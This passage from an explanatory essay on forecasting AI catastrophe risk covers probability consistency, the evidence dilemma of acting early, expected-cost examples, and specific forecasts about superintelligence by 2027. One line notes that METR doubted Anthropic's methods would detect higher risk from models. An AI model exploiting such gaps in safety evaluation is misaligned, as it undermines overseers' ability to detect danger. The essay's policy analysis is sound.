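Inconsistent estimates are also easier to spot when they are given as numbers rather than in phrases such as "extremely unlikely". Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped somebody shut down the American power grid for a day. If the sceptic also gives such an attack a 1 percent chance, the three estimates can't all be right, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

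Forecasters also note that estimates can track a developing danger. Those on the site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. But they had troop movements to watch and learned the outcome within weeks.

Probabilities of catastrophe are therefore useful for checking one's own reasoning and comparing policies, but they are a poor public justification for any policy. A ministry can ask whether a measure would make sense at a risk of 0.1 percent and at a risk of 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar, but they add that a policy should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. That test is too strict because it would rule out smoke alarms, which aren't worth buying if the chance of a fire is negligible.

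The two sides are unlikely to settle this soon. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view of AI and that of *AI 2027*.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on weak evidence may impose costly measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, it may act too late to prevent the harm.

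Which mistake is worse depends on the costs and on whether a warning would come in time. In a hypothetical case, a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and would cost 100 units, and a precaution that prevents it costs 1. If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the disaster is on its way. In that case it pays 1 if a clear warning arrives in time and 100 if it doesn't. If warnings come in time 60 percent of the time, waiting costs about 2 units on average, twice as much as acting now. If they come in time 90 percent of the time, waiting costs about half a unit. Acting now and waiting cost the same on average if warnings come in time about 81 percent of the time. If the disaster had only a 0.5 percent chance of happening, the precaution wouldn't be worth buying early even if no warning would come in time.

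Some people say they will support action only once there is decisive evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. No such evidence exists for a mystery, so they have chosen to wait and are betting that a warning will arrive in time. They may be right, but they should defend that bet. Demanding decisive evidence of safety is an equal mistake, because nobody can produce it for models not yet built, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk even from existing ones. Demanding decisive evidence is reasonable when the question is a puzzle, such as whether a developer has searched its logs for break-ins.

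People can also use the word "mystery" to excuse a vague forecast. Nobody knows what AI will do to the world, but a forecast should still be specific enough that some event could count against it. Amodei writes of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small", but he doesn't say how small, by when or with which choices. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but doesn't say what would persuade it. Even if Anthropic can't know whether AI can be built safely, it could publish the test results that would make it stop.

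The debate that Patel hosted did better, because it produced forecasts that could turn out to be badly wrong within 13 months. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

### How much of AI risk is a mystery

All four questions in the table at the start are mysteries because their answers don't exist yet, and they also count as mysteries by most of the other tests. Nobody is hiding the answers, there is far too much information rather than too little, and when a government or developer asks one of these questions, the answer depends largely on what it does next. The exception is how far AI could speed up its own improvement with a fixed stock of chips, which is a question about things rather than people and may already have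 an answer.

The questions with the most at stake are mostly mysteries, and solving the puzzles would help least with the largest of them. In the institute's examples, learning the answer to a good crux in 2030 still left more than 90 percent of each forecaster's uncertainty about a catastrophe by 2100. Puzzles might well outnumber mysteries among the questions people argue over, because many arguments are about chips, test results and what a company knew.

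Questions about the nearer future are less open. Whether AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027 depends a good deal on what developers can already see in their unreleased models, and by next autumn the question should be close to a puzzle. How the United States will treat AI in 2029 depends partly on whom Americans elect as president in November 2028. That vote hasn't happened yet, just as Russia's 1996 presidential election hadn't happened in January of that year.
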